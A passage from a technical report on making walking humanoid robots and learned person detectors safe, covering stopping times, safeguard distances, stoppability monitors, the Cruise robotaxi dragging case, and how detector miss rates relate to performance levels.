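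| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms | Measurement |

The last step accounts for about nine tenths of the slowest case, and it is also the part that nobody can certify.

The team has so far tested complete stops only for lost communication. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its wired connection and halted the safety controller's processor, three times each. In all twelve trials the robot came to a stable stand after 0.5 to 1.3 s, but twelve trials are far too few to establish a failure rate. The slowest trial slightly exceeded the time budget of 1.2 s, which is the sum of the watchdog limit and the longest measured stop, although Ding and colleagues consider the times consistent with that budget.

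The team still has to run most of the test plan, with 20 to 30 trials per scenario. The plan covers people entering the cell while the robot walks, picks up the cube or drops it, as well as emergency stops, repeated resets and false alarms. The team also has to measure how the stopping distance grows with walking speed, and how many radio messages can be lost before the watchdog stops the robot unnecessarily.

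The stop is closer to category 2 than to category 1, because the motors keep their power after the robot comes to rest. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1, but a category 1 stop ends with the power off, so a two-legged robot could complete one only after sitting or lying down.

### How far away the curtain has to stand

The response time T also determines how far the curtain has to stand from the nearest point the robot can reach. This distance is S = K × T + C. The approach speed K can be 1,600 mm/s here, which is walking speed. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains that designers may use walking speed instead of the higher hand speed once the distance exceeds 500 mm. According to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, the curtain comes with a resolution of 14 or 30 mm, so C is 0 or 128 mm. The following figures assume the 14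 mm version.

Ding and colleagues give a worst-case response time of about 1.1 s, which gives a distance of 1,600 mm/s × 1.1 s = 1,760 mm, or about 1.8 m. Their total includes only 39 ms for the radio link, but the link can be silent for 192 ms before the watchdog reacts, and a person may enter during that time. Counting the full 192 ms raises the response time to about 1.27 s and the distance to 2.0 m. The slowest trial took 1.3 s, which would give a distance of 2.1 m.

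The cell measures only 3 m by 1.5 m. If the curtain stood along a long side, no point in the cell would be 2 m away from it. If it stood along a short side, the robot would have to stay within the metre furthest from it. The designer can put the curtain further out, but then the safeguard takes up more floor space than the robot's work does.

These distances assume that the hazard stays where it is. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 adds a term for machines that move, which Pilz gives as

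S<sub>M</sub> = v₀ × T − (b/2) × t<sub>m</sub>² + (a/2) × t<sub>c</sub>²

v₀ is the machine's speed at the start, and b is its deceleration during the mechanical stopping time t<sub>m</sub>. The last part covers acceleration a during the control system's response time t<sub>c</sub>. If the robot walks towards the curtain at a constant 0.5 m/s and brakes evenly to a stop over one second, it advances 0.5 × 1.27 − 0.25 × 1² ≈ 0.39 m, and the required distance grows to about 2.4 m. Ding and colleagues calculate this advance by multiplying the speed by the whole response time and then adding the braking distance. This counts the braking twice, so their formula errs on the safe side.

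Measuring T is also harder than on a press. The usual rule, according to Pilz, is to take the highest of ten measurements. If the slowest stops occur only when the command arrives within a particular twentieth of the step cycle, ten randomly timed stops have a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of all missing that window. The tester should therefore time the stops to cover every phase of the step.

Even a correct distance protects people only if the machine stops successfully. ISO 13855 excludes protection against "gravity falls" from its scope, so it does not provide a distance for a robot that topples.

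### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

A robot can receive a stop command when it cannot stop safely. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a method for training a runtime monitor to predict when this will be the case. The study used a G1 humanoid that takes an object from a conveyor cart, carries it elsewhere and releases it.

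A separate trained controller, the fallback, performs the stop. It brings the robot into an upright stance with both feet on the floor and the arms in a fixed posture. For each state x of the robot, the monitor estimates

V(x) = Pr(the robot reaches the stance within T<sub>max</sub> and avoids every failure until then | the fallback starts in x)

Failures include falls, forbidden collisions and exceeded joint limits. Stopping the robot safely is a reach-avoid problem, because the robot has to reach one set of states while avoiding another. A state x is stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold. The result applies only to this fallback, and a better fallback would make more states stoppable.

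Learning V by stopping a real robot thousands of times would be dangerous and expensive. Sun and colleagues therefore loaded states from the task into a simulator, started the fallback from each one and labelled it by the outcome. Because the robot can stop safely from most states, random sampling yields few informative examples. PRISM repeatedly checks where the monitor makes its largest errors and takes more samples from the corresponding parts of new motions.

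The table shows two kinds of error. A false-safe prediction declares an unsafe state safe, and a false alarm does the reverse.

| Test | False-safe (share of unsafe states) | False alarms (share of safe states) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, PRISM, 7,339 training states | 12.1% | 5.7% |
| Simulation, uniform sampling, 7,212 training states | 21.7% | 3.6% |
| Simulation, uniform sampling, 12,564 training states | 10.8% | 5.2% |
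| Simulation, strictest threshold | 0.6% | 38% |
| Simulation, higher floor friction | 25.3% | 8.5% |
| Recorded motions of the real robot | 5.9% | 30% |

PRISM makes better use of simulated stops than uniform sampling does, but it still misses about one unsafe state in eight. A strict threshold nearly eliminates these misses, but the monitor would then raise an alarm in more than a third of the states in which the robot could have stopped safely.

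Sun and colleagues explain that a robot's foot normally slips a little during a hard stop, but on a floor with more grip, the robot tips over the edge of its foot instead. The monitor had learned little about such falls and missed a quarter of the unsafe states. The operating conditions should therefore specify the floor covering and the material of the robot's soles.

For the hardware test, Sun and colleagues used five new motions of a real G1. They took the states from the robot but again took the labels from simulated stops. The test therefore shows that the monitor can handle real motion data, but it does not show whether the real robot would have stopped as the simulator predicted. They also have not yet connected the monitor to the logic that triggers the fallback. An alarm is useful only if it comes while the robot can still stop, and the published error rates do not measure how early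 it comes.

Sun and colleagues argue that detecting more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2. This is plausible at most for a function that acts no more than once a year, for which SIL 2 permits up to one failure in a hundred demands. A robot that picks up objects all day may enter unsafe states many times an hour. Even at one unsafe state per hour, a miss rate of 0.62% means 6.2 × 10⁻³ dangerous failures per hour, 6,200 times the upper limit for SIL 2.

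The monitor's confidence also differs from a PFHD because it estimates the chance that one stop succeeds, based on simulated stops in a known task. It leaves out the failure rate of the computer that runs the monitor and the frequency of demands, and it can be wrong on an unfamiliar floor. Ding, Cui and Wang, who worked on both papers, are more cautious in the later Siemens study, where they say that such a monitor can reduce the risk but does not by itself provide a certifiable PFHD. For now, the monitor is more useful to designers for finding the movements from which the fallback fails.

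### Stopping with something in its hands

In most of the unsafe states in Sun and colleagues' simulations, the robot stayed upright with its legs still, but an arm hit something while moving to the fixed posture because the fallback did not account for the surroundings. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object.

Holding the arms still would avoid many of these collisions, but the robot may need them for balance, and freezing them could cause the fall that the stop should prevent. The designer therefore needs at least two versions of the stop: one for walking, in which the arms may move, and one for work at a shelf or conveyor, in which they move as little as possible. The control system must select the right version reliably, so the selection is part of the safety function.

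A load also reduces how hard the robot can brake. If a 66 kg robot holds a 15 kg box 40 cm in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass shifts forward by 15 × 40 / 81 ≈ 7 cm. In the earlier example, the toes were 15 cm ahead of the centre of mass, so the load reduces that distance to about 8 cm. The highest speed from which the robot can stop without taking another step then falls from 0.5 to about 0.25 m/s. If the manufacturer has tested stopping only with empty hands, the test therefore doesn't show that the robot can stop safely while carrying a box.

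For conventional robots, Prather and Keller cite ISO/TR 20218-1, a technical report on grippers and other tools, which recommends that a tool should not drop its load when it loses power. A spring that keeps the gripper closed is enough on a fixed arm, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on somebody while still holding the load.

Powered tools need separate treatment because a drill or knife is usually fail-passive even if the robot holding it is not. The control system can cut the tool's power at once and leave the legs energised. The designer then has to check how this affects the robot's balance, because a robot that leans into a drill loses part of its support when the bit breaks through or the arm retreats.

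The Siemens tests with a one-inch cube would reveal little about these problems, even once the tests are complete. Ding and colleagues note that an interrupted grasp may leave the workpiece in an undefined position, so the restart procedure has to include checking what the robot is holding. ISO has excluded the hazards of loads such as acid or molten metal from the draft of ISO 25785-1.

### When the fallback manoeuvre does the harm

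Unlike a two-legged robot, a car can stand still safely with its brakes on, but it can injure someone if its fallback involves driving. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the taxi braked hard, ran over her and came to a complete stop. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and travelled about 6 m at up to 11 km/h.

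Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains the second movement. After a collision, the software chose one of several responses based on factors such as the point of impact and apparent severity. In some cases the car would stay where it was, and in many others it would pull over. The software classified this collision as a side impact and started to pull over.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The car came to rest 1.78 s after the impact and moved again 0.05 s later. Remote staff connected to it while it was already pulling over. It stopped early only because the trapped pedestrian made a wheel slip, which put the car into a restricted mode. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 30 m. Her lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras throughout.

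The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so Koopman treats the case as one of functional insufficiency.

The aim of such a manoeuvre is a minimal risk condition, the least dangerous state a machine can reach when it cannot continue its task. Koopman points out that SAE J3016, a widely used document on driving automation, has a weaker definition. It requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but not necessarily the one with the lowest risk. A car at the roadside can meet this definition even if staying in the lane would have been much safer for a person underneath the car.

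Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, that is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ events per hour, which corresponds to PL c or d. The rate is this low mainly because people rarely end up under a car that has just stopped, so it does not show whether the software would respond safely when someone does.

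The missing function here is a movement lock after a collision. It should keep the car in its safe state, at rest with the brakes on, until the position of everyone nearby is known. Koopman also recommends checking under the vehicle and waiting briefly for remote assistance. The drawback is that the stopped car blocks a lane. Earlier Cruise breakdowns had obstructed traffic and drawn heavy criticism, and Koopman suspects that this pressure encouraged designers to get cars out of the way quickly. Cruise reported that its updated software would have kept the car stationary.

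The same lock makes sense for a walking robot that has touched someone. If its fallback is to step back or sit down, it may step or sit on the person it has just knocked over.

### Wheels, kneeling and distance

Putting the robot's arms and torso on a wide wheeled base can remove the problem. The base has to be stable without power, which rules out wheeled robots that balance actively. A stable base can still tip under hard braking, but the designer can calculate the maximum safe deceleration. If the centre of mass is 0.9 m high and 25 cm behind the front edge of the base, the limit is 9.81 × 0.25 / 0.9 ≈ 2.7 m/s². From 1 m/s, the robot can stop within 0.4 s and 20 cm, and afterwards the brakes hold it without power. Stairs, high thresholds and narrow footholds can justify legs, but on a flat warehouse floor a buyer should have a good reason for choosing them.

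A robot with legs can lower itself until it no longer needs to balance. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures* describe a simple version for the four-legged RBQ. When someone presses the emergency stop, the joints resist movement but no longer accept commands, and the robot may sink to the ground under its own weight. The company's safety instructions give a stopping distance of up to about 1 m on flat ground, and more on slopes. Having four legs makes the sinking fairly predictable. Damped joints would slow a two-legged robot's fall, but it could still fall sideways. POSITRON's *Safety for Humanoid Robots*, a vendor's white paper, advertises a damping function that keeps a humanoid upright. Such a function would depend on working drives, so it would need the same evidence as any other active safe state.

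A two-legged robot would have to sit or kneel under control, which takes time and can trap someone's foot. Kneeling is a poor first reaction when a person is close, but a good second stage. The robot first stops and remains standing. Once the space around it is clear, or before the battery runs low, it kneels and the control system cuts the power. This would make the stop a real category 1 stop and limit how long people depend on the balancing controller, but it would not solve the problem of the first second.

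An exclusion zone keeps people far enough away that the robot can fall without hitting them. Prather and Keller suggest shaping the zone according to the robot's current speed and direction, and choosing a stance from which it would fall away from the nearest person if it lost power. This requires the robot to detect people reliably and control the direction of its fall, and there is no standard test of either ability for humanoids.

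A fixed zone needs less from the robot. If the zone is large enough, a light curtain can cut the power through contactors and let the robot fall. For example, if the robot is 1.63 m tall, the contactors take 0.1 s to open and the fall takes one second, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 1.8 m before the robot is down. With the robot's height added, the curtain has to be about 3.4 m from a standing robot. If the robot is walking towards the curtain at 1 m/s, its momentum may add another 1.1 m. Every component in the safety chain then has a known PFHD, but an assessor would still have to accept the calculation of the fall, since ISO 13855 does not cover it. Every interruption of the curtain could also damage the robot and its load.

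The roboticist Melonee Wise objects to keeping people at a distance from robots as a general solution. Wise told Tech Briefs that wheeled mobile robots stay safe by avoiding contact, whereas a humanoid is valuable because it can touch things. This objection applies fully to a robot that hands tools to a colleague, but much less to one that moves boxes between a shelf and a conveyor. Staff need to enter that robot's area only for maintenance, and they can wait until it has knelt down and its power is off.

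## Detecting people with learned perception

A robot can stop in time only if a sensor detects the person early enough. The warehouse robot needs about 4.2 m to stop in time, and it has to detect people kneeling at a shelf or standing behind the box it carries. Certified sensors can detect that something is there but generally can't identify it. Trained camera systems can tell people from objects, but nobody can yet give a reliable upper limit on how often they miss someone.

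### What certified sensors detect

IEC 61496 is the series of standards for light curtains, laser scanners and some camera systems. These devices detect when an object enters a zone, and manufacturers use test pieces to check that they do. IEC 61496-3 (IEC, 2025), which covers laser scanners, specifies the shape of the test pieces for scanners that monitor a three-dimensional zone, and the minimum reflectivity of materials. Dark trousers reflect little light, so a scanner has to detect a dark test piece before anyone can rely on it to detect a leg in dark trousers.

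A few test pieces are enough because such a sensor uses only a person's geometry and reflectivity. IEC TS 62998-1, a 2019 technical specification for safety-related sensors of all kinds, points out that the older series covers only parts of adults' bodies in typical indoor industrial conditions.

The rules for cameras are similar. TS 61496-4-2 (IEC, 2022) covers cameras that detect objects in a zone but excludes what is needed for "complex classification" of those objects. TS 61496-4-3 (IEC, 2022), on stereo cameras, refers designers to IEC TS 62998-1 for anything it does not itself cover.

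Complex software can still be certified. In *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence*, Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021) describe a system that combines images from three sensors into a three-dimensional view and stops the machine if any object enters the danger zone. They consider established methods sufficient to assess this system because people wrote its rules. In their view, no such methods existed yet for complex learned functions.

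### What learned detection adds

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) describes a robot arm in a production hall where both staff and driverless vehicles pass. A scanner would stop the arm for every vehicle, although Kurzidem and colleagues do not regard a collision between the arm and a vehicle as a safety hazard. A detector that recognises people could let the arm keep working when only vehicles pass. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype for this purpose.

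Learned detection can also make a machine safer. A laser scanner that monitors a horizontal plane at ankle height does not detect a hand reaching in above it, but a camera can. However, a learned detector can mistake a person for a vehicle and let the arm keep moving. A scanner that cannot distinguish between the two does not introduce this error, because it stops the arm for both.

### Which needs the standards cover

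IEC TS 62998-1 addresses the detection of people more fully than the other standards. Its scope includes distinguishing people from other objects, and it notes that sensors in public places may also have to detect wheelchairs and walking sticks. It limits how often environmental influences may cause a loss of detection and sets a minimum probability that a sensor's decision is correct. These requirements qualify Prather and Keller's remark that standards set no target rate for recognising people.

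However, the specification defines detection capability as the ability to detect within limits the manufacturer states. If a manufacturer states that a sensor is for standing adults, missing a kneeling worker does not count as a loss of detection. The robot's designer still has to protect that worker. The specification has an annex on children's body sizes but none on postures.

| Need | Nearest provision | Class of gap |
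|---|---|---|
| Tell a person from a box or a vehicle | Classification, in the scope of IEC TS 62998-1 | Untested |
| Find people who are crouching, lying down or partly hidden | Limits of use that the manufacturer chooses | Untested |
| Predict where a person will move | Fixed approach speeds in ISO 13855 | Unnamed |
| Recognise a child | Tables of children's height, chest depth and head size in IEC TS 62998-1, for information only | Untested |
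| Tell a hand from a workpiece near a tool | Detection of body parts by size in IEC 61496 | Untested |

IEC is turning the specification into a full standard. Its draft, *Varnost strojev* (2026), is in English with a Slovenian cover and keeps the manufacturer's limits of use. IEC approved it for the final draft stage in May 2026 and lists the next step for February 2027.

### Specifying the function

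The following example specification is for the warehouse robot. It assumes that staff approach the robot ten times an hour and uses PL d, the usual level for industrial robots, instead of the stricter PL e from the risk graph.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| People | Adult staff in any work clothing, including full protective suits |
| Postures | Walking, standing, bending, kneeling and lying, with at least a third of the body visible |
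| Speed | Up to 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2 m/s for a hand |
| Range | 5 m |
| Lighting | Normal hall lighting, and the same hall with one lamp out |
| Time to detect | 0.3 s |
| Misses | Fewer than one in ten million approaches |
| False stops | At most one in an eight-hour shift |

The range the detector needs depends on how long it takes to detect a person. The 4.2 m distance allowed one second for the robot to stop. During another 0.3 s of detection, the person and the robot together cover up to 0.3 s × (1.6 + 1.0) m/s ≈ 0.8 m, so the detector has to work at 5 m.

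The designer also has to define a miss. Here, an approach begins when a person comes within 5 m of the walking robot, and it counts as a miss if the detector has not triggered the stop by the time the person is 4.2 m away. A later detection may still prevent an injury, but the specification should not rely on it. IEC TS 62998-1 likewise treats action after a function's stated response time as a failure to danger.

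False stops matter because staff tend to bypass a safeguard that keeps interrupting their work. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 864,000 in an eight-hour shift. If a single detection is enough to stop the robot, limiting false stops to one per shift requires a detector that mistakes a shelf or a box for a person in no more than one of those images.

### From misses per approach to failures per hour

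Because PFHD leaves out the misses of a detector that works as built, the designer has to convert them into an hourly rate before comparing them with a performance level:

dangerous misses per hour = approaches per hour × probability of a miss per approach

If people approach the machine ten times an hour, the detector must miss fewer than one in ten million approaches (10⁻⁷) to meet the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The table shows how the allowed miss rate depends on the number of approaches per hour.

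| Level, with its upper limit per hour | One approach in eight hours | Ten approaches an hour | 100 approaches an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL b (10⁻⁵) | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| PL d (10⁻⁶) | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| PL e (10⁻⁷) | 1 in 1.25 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion |

Keeping people out of the robot's aisles can therefore relax the requirement by a factor of 80. That is probably easier than making the detector 80 times better.

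The required level from the risk graph already accounts for the chance that a person will escape. Relaxing the limit because most people the robot fails to detect will step aside would count that chance twice.

*Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (2016), a paper on agricultural robots, raises a more basic objection. It suggests that performance levels govern functional safety and so do not apply directly to the detection algorithm. On this reading, it would be enough to follow recognised programming rules and meet the detection requirements of the farm machinery standard ISO 18497.

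A light curtain's performance level (PL) covers its electronics, and a test rod shows that the curtain detects what it should. The rod test works because any opaque object of the same size also interrupts the beam. No test piece can represent every person in every posture, so if a learned detector's PL covered only the electronics, its miss rate would have no limit. IEC TS 62998-1 supports converting the PL into a limit on the miss rate, since it calculates limits on the loss of detection from assumed demand rates.

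Misses also don't fit the usual division of failures into random and systematic. Mattiuzzo and colleagues explain that safety engineers assumed random faults only in hardware and attributed every software failure to a systematic fault, such as a programming error. The researchers consider this division untenable for most machine learning methods. A trained detector's misses may look random across a crowd, yet it may miss the same person in the same posture every time.

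### A measured miss rate

Kurzidem and colleagues tested their detector on 2,520 images from their laboratory, in which they had marked people 7,532 times. The detector missed 1,897 of these instances, or 25%.

That is 2.5 million times the limit of one in ten million, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 25% refers to single images, and Kurzidem and colleagues deliberately looked for scenes that common detectors find difficult. They group the dangerous cases into three types:

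- **Occlusion.** A box that a person is carrying hides most of the body from one camera.
- **Unusual postures.** A person bends down to tie a shoe. Most training images show people walking or standing upright.
- **Unexpected appearance.** A fire protection suit or a uniform changes a person's outline and colours.

All three can occur in a warehouse, and the test shows that they defeat a current detector, but not how often it would miss staff on an ordinary day. The result also applies only to an indoor hall with ceiling cameras. Tractors and excavators also operate in dust, rain and vegetation, so their designers would need separate measurements.

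Other published figures can mislead a buyer. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026), in *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, report an accuracy of up to 97%. Their system recognises authorised people at a gate, and its dangerous error is letting in an unauthorised person, so the figure does not measure how often a detector overlooks somebody. Kurzidem and colleagues also warn against mean average precision, a common score for object detectors, because it can hide dangerous errors. They recommend reporting the absolute number of misses.

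### Why more images help less than they seem to

A detector processes many images of the same person. If it misses the person in each image independently with probability p, it misses them in n images in a row with probability pⁿ. Kurzidem and colleagues calculate that 0.2518⁹ is below 10⁻⁵, so nine images would satisfy their target of PL b.

This compares a probability per sequence with a limit per hour. If there are ten approaches an hour and each depends on one such sequence, nine images give about 4 × 10⁻⁵ misses per hour, four times the PL b limit. Eleven images would be enough for PL b and twelve for PL d, and twelve images take only 0.4 s at 30 images a second.

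The assumption of independence is a much bigger problem. Kurzidem and colleagues say themselves that the calculation holds only without systematic errors, and they show examples of such errors in the same study. Somebody who is tying a shoe will still be tying it 0.4 s later, and the camera will see almost the same picture. Suppose that in a share s of all approaches the detector misses the person in every image. The probability of a miss per approach is then

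m = s + (1 − s) × pⁿ

More images reduce only the second term. If s is one in 10,000 and people approach ten times an hour, the detector misses at least one person every 1,000 hours, however many images are used. That rate is 1,000 times the PL d limit.

Using several images also forces a trade-off between false stops and missed people. If one detection in nine images is enough to stop the robot, one false detection stops it too. Requiring three detections reduces false stops but raises the probability of overlooking a person from 4 in a million to 1.4 in a thousand, even if misses are independent. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) calls the required number of detections the confirmation threshold and derives the acceptable miss probability per image from a safety target for the whole system, in this case one that triggers emergency braking. The threshold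 is therefore part of the safety specification, and the manufacturer should not adjust it later just to reduce nuisance stops.

### Adding a second detector

Kurzidem and colleagues chose two measures against systematic misses. First, three cameras cover the hall from different angles, so a box rarely hides a person from all of them. Second, conventional motion detection reacts to anything that moves, whatever its posture or clothing. Neither measure transfers easily to a walking robot, because its cameras are close together and the whole picture moves whenever the robot does. Motion detection would also miss somebody lying unconscious on the floor. Another approach from Fraunhofer IKS is a runtime monitor that looks for individual body parts, so that a visible arm or leg can reveal a person who is mostly hidden.

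In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) studied driverless freight trains. They concluded from the available performance data that a single learned detector could not reach the hazard rates for SIL 3. They proposed two independent channels and a voter that assumes an obstacle as soon as either channel reports one. If the channels report different distances, the voter uses the shorter one.

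How much a second channel helps again depends on whether the two channels' misses are independent. If each channel misses one approach in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss one in a million. At ten approaches an hour, that is still ten times the rate PL d allows. If a tenth of the misses affect both channels, both miss about one approach in 10,000, only a tenfold improvement over a single channel.

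Gleirscher and colleagues suggest using two differently trained neural networks as one option. If both were trained mainly on pictures of upright people, they may well miss the same kneeling worker. A camera and a radar should miss the same person less often, because the radar does not depend on light or clothing colour, but the designer would still have to measure how often this happens.

### What a manufacturer may certify today

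Kurzidem and colleagues write that no guideline or standard explicitly explains how to integrate machine learning into safety-critical applications. For sensors on machines this is a little too strong. IEC TS 62998-3, published in 2023, allows algorithms based on training data and sets several duties for their manufacturers:

- They must ensure the quality of the training data, for example under the data quality standard ISO/IEC 25012.
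- They must verify how the algorithm affects detection and response time, and how the training data affect detection.
- They must show that their tests represent the intended use. Simulated tests are permitted.
- Filters that reduce false stops must not cause dangerous misses or delay the reaction beyond the stated time.

These duties let a manufacturer follow either the functional safety standards or general standards for systems and software engineering. The manufacturer also chooses the test scenes and argues that they are representative. An assessor can check that argument but has no common set of scenes for comparing two products.

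At least one learned detector has a functional safety certificate. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces a camera sensor that stops a machine when it detects a person in a danger zone. The sensor is certified to SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508.

A buyer cannot tell from the SIL how often the sensor misses people. IEC TS 62998-1 says that general standards such as IEC 61508 give too little guidance on whether a sensor can detect the specified object in certain environmental conditions. The buyer should ask which postures, clothing, distances and lighting the assessor examined, and how many times the sensor missed a person in the tests.

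Other certificates and safety claims concern warnings to a driver. LUIS sells an AI camera with configurable warning zones and a certificate under GS-Bau-70, a German test scheme for construction machinery. For another model, LUIS's *The world's first safe AI camera* advertises functionally safe communication with the vehicle. That claim covers only how the camera transmits its signal, so the detection result it sends could still be wrong. ifm's collision warning system compares its learned person detection with data from a 3D sensor, according to Port Strategy's *Enhanced driving safety with AI camera for person detection* (2025). All these products can help an attentive driver, but a driverless machine has no driver to act on the warnings.

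In *Bridging the Gap between AI Standards and Safe AI*, O'Brien (2025) calls the risks of designing and validating learned models for safety-critical tasks an open problem. O'Brien works for the certifier exida, where a team is developing a certification scheme for safety functions that use machine learning.

### The missing worked example

If no standard fits, a manufacturer can present an assurance case, a structured argument that the machine is safe enough for a stated use. In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), from two German federal agencies and a Fraunhofer institute, looked for assurance cases in machinery. The paper, presented at the European safety conference ESREL, discusses law, standards and research and reports no measurements.

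They found no detailed assurance case for AI in machinery, although researchers have published examples for pedestrian detection in cars. Neither ISO 13849 nor IEC 61508 covers assurance cases. Wolny and colleagues use a learned person detector to show how the EU's Machinery Regulation and AI Act interact, and point out that the detector's legal class may depend on whether a harmonised standard exists. They also mention monitoring the danger zone of a circular saw, which is already available as an assistance function and could one day become a safety function.

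They describe a difficulty with assurance cases, many of which rely on the word "sufficient". A developer may split the claim that a detector is sufficiently safe into two claims, that the training data are sufficiently good and that the trained model is sufficiently correct. But how good the data must be depends on how correct the model has to be, so nobody can check the two claims separately. An explicit limit on missed detections per approach would give both claims a common measure, but the developer would still need evidence that the claims are true.

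Wolny and colleagues propose that researchers, companies and authorities develop a public example together and collect objections to each step. They concede that the empirical evidence for the value of assurance cases is weak. They also suggest introducing products gradually, starting with a few machines under human supervision and adding more as field data confirm the assumptions. For a person detector, one such assumption is the share s of approaches in which it misses the person in every image. A company could measure s by running the detector alongside a conventional safeguard that still controls the machine, and having people review every approach the detector missed.

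## Noticing unfamiliar conditions and changed models

The miss rate of a person detector and the stopping time of a walking robot hold only for the conditions and the software version in which somebody measured them. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, express the error rate of a learned component as

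error rate = Σ O(x) × e(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. O(x) is the probability that x occurs in operation, and e(x) is 1 if the component gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. A new version of the component changes e, and new surroundings change O. Suppose a detector misses one person in 10,000 in good light and one in 100 in poor light. If 1% of approaches happen in poor light, it misses about one person in 5,000 overall. If lamps fail and half of approaches then happen in poor light, it misses one in 200, although the detector has not changed.

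Small changes in conditions can make a learned controller perform much worse. The National Academies describe a racing drone with a learned controller that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. On a slightly different track, human champions beat it easily.

The warehouse robot therefore needs two safety functions that no existing standard lists. One stops the robot's work when conditions are outside its design limits. The other keeps the robot disabled after its controller is changed, until someone has checked the new version.

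### Limits that ordinary sensors can measure

Some operating conditions are physical quantities that a conventional sensor can compare with a fixed limit. The limits in this table are examples for the warehouse robot.

| Condition | Sensor | Limit | What the sensor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Light sensor | At least 200 lux | The shadow under a shelf where somebody is kneeling |
| Slope | Inclinometer | At most 2° | A ramp one step ahead |
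| Dust | Optical dust sensor | Visibility of at least 10 m | A cloud that begins 5 m away |
| Floor friction | Slip of the foot at each step | A range with a lower and an upper limit | A puddle, until a foot lands in it |

Friction needs an upper limit too. Sun and colleagues found that a robot can also tip over during a hard stop if the floor has too much grip.

Engineers can verify and certify such rules with established methods, so this part of the function can have a PFHD. Choosing the limits is harder. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) defines conditions for a driverless combine harvester that switches off its autonomous function only in heavy rain or dense fog, so the thick dust cloud in one of the test scenarios would not trigger a switch-off. The German machinery association VDMA has a working group on testing sensors that detect people around farm machines.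 According to *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (2025), the group is trying to reduce crop type, soil and terrain to a few features that matter to a sensor. These features vary more as the tests get closer to real field conditions, which makes the tests harder to standardise.

A limit on operating conditions also helps only if something measures those conditions. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. They defined its operating conditions as clear daylight without fog and six ranges for position and attitude, such as a roll angle of at most 10°. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images lay within the six ranges. Their monitor could not check for fog because the dataset contains no weather information.

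### Inputs that are unfamiliar to a learned component

The person detector can fail on a worker in a fire protection suit even when light, slope and dust are all within limits. No ordinary sensor measures how unusual an image is, so this part of the function needs statistical methods.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to show where a learned component can go wrong. A Chinese sign is outside the operating conditions of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is within them but appears in too few training images. The network may also have failed to learn another sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. Faults in the machine can also make inputs unfamiliar, for example when a worn camera mount vibrates or when one program sends a temperature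 in Fahrenheit to another that expects Celsius.

A model can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and still make errors on familiar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) ran experiments on common image datasets and warned in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that good detection of unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. They recommend judging a monitor by how many of the model's wrong outputs it catches.

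### How one detector works

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, present FIPER, a detector for robots whose controllers learned from human demonstrations. It works in five steps:

1. A neural network with fixed random weights converts the controller's internal summary of each camera image into a list of numbers. A second network has learned to predict these numbers from successful runs. Its prediction error is small for familiar images and larger for unfamiliar ones, and this error is the first score.
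2. The controller generates a batch of possible next movements. The second score is the entropy of these movements. It is low if they fall into a few clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and high if they follow no clear pattern.
3. FIPER adds up each score over a short time window, so a single odd image has little effect.
4. Successful runs provide the thresholds: 50 per task in simulation and 10 per task on real robots. The designer chooses what share of good runs may trigger a false alarm.
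5. If both sums exceed their thresholds, FIPER raises an alarm. The designer has to supply the fallback.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They provoked failures by changing details such as the size of blocks or the starting position of the rope. The table gives averages over all five tasks. The last column shows when the alarm came, as a share of the maximum run length.

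| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Good runs left alone | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores too high | Constant | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Both scores too high | Varies during the run, cautious about false alarms | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Both scores too high | Varies during the run, more sensitive | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Either score too high | Constant | 93% | 43% | 20% |
| Either score too high | Varies during the run, more sensitive | 100% | 5% | 2% |

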